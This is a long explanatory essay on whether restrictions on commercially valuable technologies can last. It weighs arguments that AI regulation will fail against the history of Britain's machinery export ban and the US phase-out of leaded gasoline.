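# Valuable technologies whose restrictions held despite strong commercial demand

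## What does it mean for a restriction to hold against commercial demand?

A technology restriction is a law that bans, limits or phases out the production, sale or use of a technology. Most such laws meet little resistance, because few people earn much from what they forbid. But some restrict a product that sells well and that its makers want to keep selling. Governments did this with lead in gasoline, asbestos and Germany's nuclear power plants, and each restriction has lasted for years or decades in at least some places.

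That record fits poorly with the demand-pull theory, a common view of technology and law. According to this theory, the more commercial value a technology offers, the less likely a restriction on it is to last. On this view, a ban removes the legal supply but leaves the buyers, who will pay extra to anyone willing to break or evade the law. Producers who lose sales lobby for repeal. If only some countries have the ban, the business moves to the others, and legislators at home start to hear about lost jobs and exports. These pressures grow with the value of the product, but the reasons for the ban do not necessarily grow with it.

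### The theory at its strongest

The most careful version is Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which asks whether AI that could replace most human labour would push world economic growth above 30% a year, and whether regulation might prevent it. They took regulation seriously as an obstacle because training an advanced model needs a lot of large, visible computing hardware, and because an alarming accident might frighten governments into acting. But they thought the potential gains were too big. An increase in output of several orders of magnitude would discourage governments from imposing limits and give everyone else strong incentives for "eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". Military rivalry would add to this, since no state wants to be without the better system.

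Erdil and Besiroglu also doubted that regulation would hold because training runs (the computation that produces new models) could become harder to detect. Estimates from computer vision suggested that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months as software improves, or falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 16 over three years. A training run that a regulator can spot today may later fit into a much smaller facility, and policing it would take ever more surveillance. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth, but allowed that regulation might delay it.

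Only the incentive argument is about commercial demand. The feasibility argument is separate, because falling costs make a ban harder to enforce even when the potential reward is modest. *The Closing Window* (2026) relies mostly on feasibility. It argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, even if most people agree that they should, as AI chips spread to smaller countries and researchers publish ways of training models across scattered machines.

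Two years after the growth paper, Besiroglu and Erdil joined Matthew Barnett in making a much bolder claim. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. One of its examples is the US government's attempt in the 1990s to control strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and ends with a recruitment notice, so the writers had an interest in the conclusion.

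They also conceded that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well and cost nearly as little. Their example was nuclear power, since people without it can burn coal or gas. This matters for the three cases because, on this version of the theory, closing a reactor proves very little, and the real test would be a ban on a technology with no good substitute.

Luke Drago, who runs his own AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that no example could count against this position. He argues that, on this view, a technology that arrived early cannot have offered a decisive advantage, and one that people could have developed but did not cannot have been decisively important, so the verdict on a technology's usefulness follows from when, or whether, people developed it. This is a fair criticism of how the essay he is answering handles its examples, but it is less damaging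 to the theory itself, provided that someone measures a product's value without looking at whether the restriction survived.

The theory can prevent restrictions even if it is wrong, because legislators who believe it will not try to impose them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal reasoned that because AI is unstoppable, attempts to pause it are unfeasible.

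### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Both the 2023 paper and the 2025 essay draw historical evidence from the Industrial Revolution. Jeremy (1973), *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws that Parliament passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Parliament wanted to stop foreigners from making cloth and other goods as cheaply as British manufacturers did. Erdil and Besiroglu, relying on Jeremy (1977), *Damming the Flood*, call the policy largely ineffective. They write that smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country for decades, and that Parliament gave up the policy in the 1840s.

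The parliamentary record supports their account of the smuggling. William Gladstone, who moved the repeal in August 1843, told the Commons that the law was "nugatory" in practice. According to Hansard, the printed record of debates, he explained that exporters shipped machines in pieces. Customs officers might seize a few parts, but these were worthless without the rest, so the original owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them again. A customs official had called the law inefficient in 1824, and he told a committee the same in 1841.

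In the 1841 debate recorded in Hansard as *exportation of machinery*, the Manchester member Mark Philips read out the machine-makers' figures for what smugglers charged: 40 to 50% of a bulky machine's value, 10 to 25% for a small one, and 25% on average for everything a cotton mill needed. Philips also knew of a man who had exported five hundred cutters for finishing woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters. The machine-makers wanted the export ban repealed, which is a reason to treat their figures with care. Testimony from witnesses who opposed repeal is better evidence, and The Spectator reported in June 1841 that they had admitted how easily machinery left the country and conceded that an effective ban would have to cover even iron and steel.

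So the ban did not keep the machines in Britain, but it is less clear whether it slowed their spread. A charge of 25% on a whole mill is substantial, and Gladstone thought that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more than British ones. Smuggled machines were also not always useful. Jeremy describes a spinning mule, a machine for making fine yarn, that reached Philadelphia in 1783, where a mechanic tried to assemble it and failed. He lists efforts to discourage the transfer among the factors that shaped its timing. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that England failed to slow the diffusion meaningfully goes somewhat further than this evidence supports.

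### Restraint that leaves little trace

The machinery ban is famous partly because it failed. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks that failed restrictions are generally better known than successful ones. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that states or firms delayed or dropped, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and worries about risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

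Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss. People remember weapons that escaped control better than weapons nobody built, which get little mention and may have left no records. When people do find an abandoned project, they assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would have rushed to build it if they had seen a chance. Technologies that nobody deployed therefore go uncounted, and restraint looks rarer than it was.

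This is a good reason to distrust any law of history inferred from a few famous failures, but it is weaker evidence against the demand-pull theory. Most of Maas's deliberate cases are military or state projects with no paying customers, and he grants that sponsors sometimes stopped because they thought a project too costly or redundant, as the theory would predict. He is also cautious about AI, because long development without a profitable product along the way and control by a single institution seem to have helped past restraint, and he finds these features weak or absent in AI. A fairer test of the theory would use products that people were already buying.

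### Value, and who gets it

How much a restriction gives up depends on what people can use instead. The *gross commercial value* of a product is what it earns or saves its makers and users in a year. Its *net commercial value* is the gross value minus what the best available substitute would provide, allowing for the cost of switching:

net value = gross value − (value from the substitute − cost of switching)

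If a product is worth 100 a year, a substitute would provide 90, and switching costs the equivalent of 5 a year, then a ban gives up a net value of 15 a year, although the product's makers will cite the full 100.

Gladstone argued for repeal with a calculation of this kind. By 1843 foreign mills could buy Belgian machines of equal quality for 20 to 30% more than the British price. If exports became legal, carriage would still add about 10% to the price of a British machine, and import duty another 10 to 15%, so he put the foreign buyer's gain at 5 to 10%. That estimate assumes the Belgian machine was 30% dearer; at 20% there would be no gain. Opponents of free export had estimated that machinery made up at most 5% of the value of the finished goods. The law therefore denied foreign manufacturers an advantage of a quarter to a half of one per cent on what they sold.

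This complicates Erdil and Besiroglu's use of the episode. The smuggling of earlier decades, when foreigners had few machine-makers of their own, does suggest that bans on valuable technology fail. The repeal doesn't, because Parliament dropped the law when it was keeping very little from foreigners.

The ban had helped to bring that about. Gladstone blamed it for the rise of the Belgian industry, whose machinery exports grew from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. A restriction or a subsidy can reduce net value by helping to create a substitute. Drago makes a similar point about renewable electricity, which governments supported long before it could compete with coal. An estimate of net value should therefore state the date it applies to.

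Political pressure depends on *value capture*, the part of a technology's value that particular firms can keep and so have reason to lobby for. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects case studies of technologies that people declined to pursue, defines these as cases where some actor could have expected to capture substantial value but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect that actor. In 1843, for example, foreign mill owners stood to gain from cheaper machines but had no vote in Parliament. The British machine-makers, who had a voice there, told Gladstone that relaxing the law would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 in orders, about ten times what they could otherwise expect. They were incumbents, the firms that already make or operate the restricted technology, and Philips said nearly all of them had petitioned.

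### Three tests

A restriction *held* if it stayed in force, and people obeyed it, while those who wanted the product could still have profited from it. Length of life is not enough. Britain had laws against exporting machinery for well over a century and exporters broke them throughout. For a restriction to count against the demand-pull theory, it should pass three tests:

1. Demand for the product existed when the restriction came in. Human cloning does badly here. Barnett and colleagues treat it as an apparent counterexample and answer that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so there has been little temptation to resist.
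2. The restriction survived a serious attempt to reverse it. If nobody with money or votes tried, its survival says little about how strong it was.
3. Use fell because of the restriction. Sales can collapse for other reasons, such as a cheaper rival or a change of taste, and a government that then bans the product is only tidying up.

The machinery ban clearly passes the demand test. It arguably passes the reversal test too, since Parliament reviewed the whole policy in 1824 and 1825, let skilled workers emigrate, and kept controls on machines for another eighteen years. It fails the use test because foreign mills kept acquiring the machines.

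Passing all three would show that a restriction held, but not that it gave up much value. Barnett and colleagues could accept every such case and reply that the restriction held because there was a good substitute. Answering them requires estimating net value from prices and costs. Inferring low value just because a ban survived would be the circular reasoning that Drago objects to.

### The three cases

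American companies began selling gasoline with tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops engine knock, in 1923. US regulators started to cut the permitted amount in the 1970s, and from 1996 federal law prohibited leaded fuel for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The restriction is now nearly worldwide, but it took decades to spread, and demand had mostly prevailed for about half a century before the cuts began.

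Bans on asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders used in cement and insulation, have closed some national markets while the trade continues elsewhere. Iceland banned most uses in 1983, and the European Union's ban on nearly all remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, took full effect in 2005. Dozens of other countries also have bans. But Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine asbestos, and India still buys large amounts of it.

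Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, and reversed that extension in 2011. Operators shut the last three plants on 15 April 2023. Of the three cases, this is the clearest decision to give up working equipment, but it applied to only one country, and neighbours such as France kept their reactors running and could sell Germany electricity.

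## Why was leaded gasoline sold for fifty years after the first deaths, and what turned policy against it?

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before lighting it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but it can make part of the mixture ignite by itself at the wrong moment. Drivers hear this as knock. Knock wastes power and can damage the engine, and around 1920 it limited how much compression car makers could use. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

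On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding 2 to 4 grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline would stop engine knock for about a penny. Thomas Midgley led the team under Charles Kettering, the company's head of research.

### Why the makers chose lead

They already knew of other remedies. *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005), a history that draws on company archives, reports that gasoline with 10 to 20% ethanol resisted knock just as well, and that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends by 1925. Some American refiners sold blends with benzene. Two months before the discovery that lead reduced knock, Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol.

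The cost of ethanol is harder to estimate. Midgley put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, which would have ruled it out. The Ford Motor Company, a competitor of General Motors, cited 10 to 20 cents in 1925. At Ford's price, the alcohol in a gallon of one-fifth blend would have cost 2 to 4 cents, less the price of the gasoline it replaced, so adding alcohol may have cost no more than adding lead.

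Lead was clearly more profitable for its makers than alcohol. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could treat a fifth of the country's gasoline and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. A patent alone does not explain the choice, because Midgley also patented an alcohol and gasoline blend in 1920, according to Kovarik's *Timeline*. Popular accounts usually cite the lead patent, and an opinion piece in HuffPost contrasts leaded gasoline's protection with the position of other additives. Any distillery could make alcohol, and a blend would have displaced up to a fifth of the gasoline that an oil company sold, whereas one supplier could control lead, and a few grams of it displaced almost no gasoline. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed that supplier, the Ethyl Corporation, whose name left out the word "lead". Their partner was DuPont,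 a chemical company that owned part of General Motors.

### The poisonings and the 1925 conference

Chemists had warned about the additive before it went on sale. In 1922 William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

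The first people killed by leaded gasoline were the workers who made it. Seven died at the Dayton and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, and few outsiders noticed. Then, in late October, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within days. At DuPont's plant so many workers saw imaginary insects that they called it the "house of butterflies". Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths across the three sites, while the figures add up to at least 11 in Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

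New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. These bans were so little remembered by 1984 that the *New York Times*, which had covered them, called Chicago's ban that year the first of its kind.

The companies answered with a study in which the US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded fuel and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the work and controlled when the results came out. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and kept lead dust from collecting the way it would in a street.

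On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought more than a hundred people from industry and public health to Washington. The companies argued that better factory practice would protect workers, that nobody had shown harm to the public, and that the country needed the additive. Frank Howard of Ethyl called it an "apparent gift of God". Kettering conceded that alcohol and some other fuels prevented knock but said this could not be done for the great volume of ordinary gasoline, which was at least arguable. Midgley had made a stronger claim in April, telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, but his own research contradicted this.

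The public health scientists wanted the manufacturers to prove that leaded gasoline was safe before selling any more. Hamilton asked how anyone could control a poison across a whole country as one might within a factory. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed.

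The meeting lasted less than seven hours, though the organisers had planned for several days and a discussion of alternatives. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of six medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and relied on a study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It also had an estimate from Ethyl's laboratory that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik thinks the estimate badly misled the committee, because lead builds up only in a fairly new engine and later leaves with the exhaust.

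In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and that wider use might create hazards it could not yet observe. It called for publicly funded further studies, which the Public Health Service never carried out. Instead the service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl agreed. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained the company's additive.

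### How Robert Kehoe set the burden of proof

With no public research, Robert Kehoe, the industry's own medical adviser, became the main authority on lead. He was medical director of Ethyl and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had started with a $130,000 gift. He held that people naturally absorb lead and their bodies can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold.

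In his early work, Kehoe measured lead in men who handled tetraethyl lead and in men with other jobs at the same plant. He found it in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the body. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes, so he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, and took this as confirmation.

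Kehoe also had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. From this work he set the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which a doctor could see symptoms. A critic of leaded gasoline therefore had to find people with visible poisoning and show that gasoline had caused it, although they also took in lead from food, water and paint. Few scientists outside the industry had the money to try. The industry only had to point out that nobody had met this standard, rather than prove that its product was safe.

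Ethyl also limited competition from rival fuels by refusing to let wholesalers handle its additive if they cut prices or put alcohol or benzene in their other fuels. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1940. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded gasoline as unsafe.

### Patterson's measurements and Needleman's teeth

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He was calculating the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed much stricter ways to keep it out, then used them to compare modern lead levels with those before industry. He and his colleagues measured lead in datable layers of Greenland ice, in mummies from before the Iron Age, and in tuna from the deep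 Pacific.

In a 1965 article, Patterson estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Needleman and Gee report that he put the lead in human bodies at roughly 600 times the pre-industrial level. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while industry and transport emitted millions of tonnes.

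These results undermined Kehoe's reasoning, because the Dayton workers and the Mexican farmers all carried industrial lead already. Finding lead in both groups showed that exposure was typical, not that it was natural or safe. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, recommended printing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. But his measurements established only that people carried far more lead than their ancestors. He believed that harm increased continuously with exposure but had not shown this in patients.

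Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the European chapter, looked for that harm in children. His team collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren (Kovarik says 2,500), because lead stays in teeth for years, while a blood test reflects recent exposure. They measured the lead in the teeth and compared it with the children's intelligence and school performance, allowing for family circumstances. Children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance, and the study, published in 1979, linked higher lead to a loss of about 5 IQ points.

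Industry representatives called the difference small, and for one child it might be, but a shift in the average greatly changes how many children have very low or very high scores. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. If the whole distribution moves down by 5 points, that share rises to 4.8%, and the share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

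A study of this kind cannot rule out every other cause. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industries accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the accusation and a later federal inquiry cleared him. Other researchers found similar effects, and a 2005 pooled analysis of seven groups of children associated a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of 6 IQ points. By then doctors had stopped defining lead poisoning by visible symptoms alone, as *Lead Poisoning in Historical Perspective* (2000) describes.

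Needleman's study appeared too late, however, to explain the first federal limits on lead. The EPA had issued those in 1973.

### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides, mainly to reduce smog. General Motors proposed to meet the limits with a catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a platinum surface, where harmful gases react to form less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so a car with a converter has to run on unleaded fuel, whether or not lead harms people.

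General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, could accept this because it no longer had a share in Ethyl. It and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, by which time General Motors had been working on converters for at least four years. General Motors now wanted to sell cars that could not use leaded gasoline.

In January 1973 the EPA required enough gasoline stations to offer at least one unleaded grade to fuel new cars that had catalytic converters, and banned leaded fuel from those cars. Oil companies sued, and in *Amoco Oil v. EPA* (1974) the appeals court in Washington upheld most of the rule. Judge J. Skelly Wright noted in his opinion for the court that the agency had a separate rule to limit the lead in all gasoline. Most cars with converters arrived from the 1975 model year onwards, and owners of older cars could keep buying leaded fuel.

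### A separate rule for health

The Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if it would damage emission controls or if its emissions "will endanger the public health". In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the health rule as young EPA employees. Their first proposal, in 1972, relied on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in the blood. Independent scientists criticised it, so the agency turned to evidence that children were swallowing street dust and dirt containing lead from exhaust.

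Patterson's work had helped raise the issue, and the EPA thought he was probably right, but it left his studies out of its main case. They did not link a specific amount of lead in gasoline to a specific effect, and a successful court challenge to them could have overturned the rule.

Much of the government opposed the rule. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Specialists in childhood poisoning worried that the issue would distract from lead paint, which caused the worst cases. Opponents also argued that a health rule was unnecessary because leaded gasoline would disappear as drivers replaced their cars with ones that had catalytic converters. During the oil shortage of late 1973, a newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated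 30,000.

The agency decided only after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order requiring a decision within 30 days. The resulting rule of late 1973 would cut the average lead content of all gasoline in yearly steps, from about 2.2 grams per gallon to half a gram.

### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the health rule, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit initially set it aside in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The panel held that the EPA needed facts showing that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this lead caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. This was close to the standard Kehoe had defended for forty years.

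In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and reversed the panel by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Wright began with the word "endanger". He reasoned that danger does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Congress had told the agency to prevent injuries, which the agency could not do if it had to wait for them to occur.

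Ethyl replied that harm should at least be probable. The majority disagreed. It treated danger as depending on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of great harm could justify action, as could a large chance of lesser harm. It cited another appeals court's ruling on a company that had dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water. That court had accepted a "potential" danger of cancer as sufficient. The EPA had made a stronger claim about lead, finding a "significant" risk.

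The companies also wanted the agency to judge lead from exhaust by itself. Wright answered that if airborne lead gave someone 30 micrograms per 100 grams of blood and food gave another 30, neither amount alone would be dangerous, but the total of 60 would be. The government could never act on either source under Ethyl's approach.

The agency's evidence consisted of calculations of how much lead people absorb from air, surveys of city residents, two experiments with controlled diets, and measurements of lead in street dust. No single study was conclusive, but the majority thought the studies could support one another and that judges should ask only whether the agency's conclusion was rational. It added that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead. The ruling removed the requirement to prove harm before regulating, but it did not establish that leaded gasoline was harming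 the public or oblige the EPA to act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in June 1976.

### Health evidence or the converter?

Bridbord and Hanson call the health rule a clear case of science changing policy. Needleman and Gee suspect that damage to a machine had counted for more than damage to people. The order of events supports Needleman and Gee on unleaded fuel. The agency completed the converter rule first, and that rule depended only on an engineering fact that was easy to demonstrate. The agency produced the health rule only after a court ordered it to, and the rule survived by one vote. Without the converter, supporters of the health rule would also have faced car makers who still wanted leaded fuel.

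But the converter on its own would have removed lead slowly. When the court ruled in 1976, about 90% of American gasoline still contained lead, although most new cars needed unleaded. Kovarik puts the leaded share at 40% as late as 1985. If that fuel had kept the 1973 average of 2.2 grams a gallon, the average across all gasoline would have been about 0.9 grams, 60% lower than a decade earlier. The health rule's target was 0.5 grams by 1979. The comparison is rough, because refiners might have changed the lead content for other reasons even without the limits, but it suggests that the health rule greatly sped up the removal of lead.

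Lead use in gasoline fell by about half between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Both the health rule and the rule protecting catalytic converters were in force during those years, so the decline does not show how much each contributed. The health rule was also a safeguard in case engineers found a converter that tolerated lead, and it gave countries without converters a reason to act.

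Car makers adopted the catalytic converter to meet limits that Congress had set on other pollutants, largely to protect health. The evidence about lead itself gave regulators a reason to cut it in fuel for the cars already on the road. The converter also weakened commercial demand for lead, because every new car that needed unleaded fuel reduced Ethyl's market. The health rule still had to withstand demand from the owners of older cars and the companies that supplied them. Older cars still used most of the gasoline sold in 1976.

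## How did a gradual timetable remove lead from gasoline?

The EPA's 1973 health rule scheduled yearly cuts in lead, starting in 1975 with an average limit of 1.7 grams per gallon. But the agency kept postponing the limits, and Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, date the first one that refineries had to meet to October 1979. The earlier fall in lead was therefore probably due more to drivers buying new cars with catalytic converters than to the health rule, although some refiners may have started early because they knew limits were coming.

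From 1979 the federal limits tightened as follows:

| From | Grams of lead per gallon | Gasoline covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 (0.8 in the first year for refineries that raised unleaded output by 6%) | leaded and unleaded, averaged together |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | leaded only |
| January 1996 | lead additives banned | all gasoline for road vehicles |

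The 1979 limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon was an average across a refinery's whole output. A refinery that made half its gasoline unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon, and if it raised the unleaded share to 60%, it could put in 1.25 grams. The EPA designed the limit this way to encourage refiners to make more unleaded fuel. By 1982 unleaded gasoline was well established, and the agency began to limit the lead in leaded gasoline alone. The new limit was 1.1 grams per leaded gallon. Leaded fuel was only about 40% of sales by 1985, so this came to about 0.44 grams per gallon across all gasoline, less than the earlier limit allowed. The average would keep falling as old cars were scrapped.

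Small refineries had looser lead limits at first. In 1979, the smallest could average 2.65 grams per gallon, more than the national average before the limits began. About 60% of refineries counted as small, though they made a much smaller share of the gasoline. The EPA ended these exceptions in July 1983.

The timetable was gradual only at the beginning. In August 1984 the EPA proposed a limit of 0.1 grams. It considered giving refiners until 1988, but chose January 1986 after a cost-benefit study strongly favoured the cut. The legal limit fell by 91% in about six months. The EPA allowed the last 0.1 grams because it believed that some older engines needed lead to protect their valve seats. Fuel with that much lead stayed legal until the ban in 1996, but by then refiners had already removed virtually all the lead. The limits set in the 1980s therefore did more than the ban to reduce the use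 of lead.

Newell and Rogers compared the actual decline in lead use with the decline that would have occurred if leaded fuel had disappeared only as the cars that used it were replaced. By 1981 lead use had fallen to a level that replacing old cars alone would not have reached until about 1987. Between 1979 and 1988 the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the total reduction, or more than half a million tons of lead, and replacing old cars accounted for most of the rest.

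### The attempt to relax the limits

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced that it would review the lead limits as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. According to *Leading the Charge*, Loeb's history of the episode, all sides expected the government to weaken them. The makers of lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was disappearing anyway. Small refiners said they could not comply in time, and at first most of the refining industry wanted the rules repealed. The EPA considered delaying its deadlines and loosening the standards.

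In October 1982 the government tightened its limits on lead in gasoline instead of relaxing them, partly because refiners no longer agreed with each other. Several large companies had already bought equipment that could remove more lead than the law required, and at a lower cost than small refineries faced. If the government dropped the limits, their competitors would go back to cheap lead and the investment would be wasted. The large companies came to prefer keeping the rules and ending the exemptions for small refineries.

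Small refineries also lost other government help. Federal controls on oil supplies had favoured them during the 1970s, and the number of American refineries had grown from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. The Reagan administration removed those controls in 1981, and within two years the number had fallen back to its 1973 level. This made small refiners more desperate for relief from the lead limits, but it also reduced the number of companies asking for it. Those that remained challenged the 1982 rules and won only slightly longer deadlines.

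Environmental groups, health officials and the EPA's own staff also opposed the relaxation. They had new evidence from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II), in which the government sampled Americans aged 6 months to 74 years, excluding soldiers and people in institutions. The survey covered 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980, and laboratories tested blood from 9,933 of them for lead, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian newsletter.

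In its preliminary analysis, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) found that average blood lead had fallen 36.7%, from 15.8 micrograms per decilitre in February 1976 to 10.0 in February 1980. It fell among both sexes, all races and all ages. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so the CDC checked whether the drop came from differences in the seasons, regions, incomes or urban-rural mix sampled. None of these explained it, and neither did laboratory error. Blood lead fell along with the amount of lead used in gasoline, which changed more clearly than any other known source of exposure. In the full analysis, published in June 1983, Joseph Annest and his colleagues found that this correlation was very unlikely to be due to chance.

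A correlation over four years doesn't rule out other causes. If gasoline were the only source that changed, a 37% fall in blood lead after a 50% fall in gasoline lead would imply that about three quarters of the lead in Americans' blood came from gasoline. An experiment in Turin suggests a smaller share. Refiners there used lead from Broken Hill in Australia, whose distinctive mix of isotopes let researchers recognise it in blood. When refiners stopped using it in 1979, the change in people's blood suggested that gasoline supplied about 30% of the lead in their bodies. Gasoline was a major source by either estimate. The American figure may be higher because Americans breathed in more exhaust than Italians, or because they were also getting less lead from other sources over those four years.

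NHANES II showed that the average American's blood lead could fall by a third in four years, though it could not by itself show that these amounts of lead were harmful. The drop made it hard to argue, as the industry had since Robert Kehoe's time, that lead from gasoline was too minor to matter. Newell and Rogers describe the CDC's findings as the reason the administration suddenly needed an alternative to repeal. The findings and the split among refiners came at about the same time, so it is hard to say whether either would have been enough alone.

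### Trading lead credits

The alternative was to let refiners trade lead allowances. EPA analysts had suggested this earlier and found little support, but in 1982 it appealed to nearly every side. The limits would stay, large refiners could sell their spare allowances, small refiners could buy them to gain more time to comply, and the White House could call the result a market policy. It was the first large programme of tradable pollution permits.

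Refineries could now meet the limit jointly. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter when the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, so each may use 110 million grams. The first averages 0.8 grams per gallon and uses 80 million grams, 30 million under its allowance. The second averages 1.4 grams per gallon and uses 140 million, 30 million over. The second buys 30 million grams of credit from the first, and both then report 110 million grams to the EPA. Together they have used 220 million grams in 200 million gallons, an average of 1.1 grams per gallon.

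Credits usually cost less than a cent a gram in the early years. At that price, the second refinery would have paid less than $300,000, or less than 0.3 cents for each gallon it made. Buying credits would have saved it money if removing the lead cost more. The trade would not have exposed people living near the second refinery to more lead, because the lead came out of car exhausts wherever people drove.

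In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save credits for later, which it called banking. A refinery that made 100 million gallons in the last quarter of 1985 at 0.3 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 0.5, could save 20 million grams. In 1986 it could then make 100 million gallons at 0.2 grams, twice the new limit, in each of two quarters. Refineries earned no credits for going below 0.1 grams, because the agency did not want to encourage fuel that might damage older engines. They could use saved credits until the end of 1987, and from 1988 every refinery had to meet the 0.1 limit by itself.

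Banking gave refiners a reason to remove lead earlier than they had to. In 1985 they banked credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, while the EPA had expected at most 9.1 billion. The agency had estimated that banking 9.1 billion grams would save about $226 million, so the actual savings were probably larger.

The savings from trading are less certain, because the EPA kept no full record of prices. Newell and Rogers cite Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars, which was based on scattered reports of what refiners paid. The amount of trading is better evidence that refiners found credits useful. Traded credits rose from about 7% of the lead refiners used in the third quarter of 1983 to over half by the second quarter of 1987. Suzi Kerr and David Maré estimated that the cost and trouble of finding a partner and agreeing on a price prevented only about a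 tenth of worthwhile trades.

### New equipment

Refiners had to replace the octane that lead had provided. Some used other additives, such as MTBE, which replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final cut in lead. Isomerization, which rearranges the molecules in gasoline into shapes that resist knock better, supplied another 40%. Most of the rest came from running or expanding other refinery processes.

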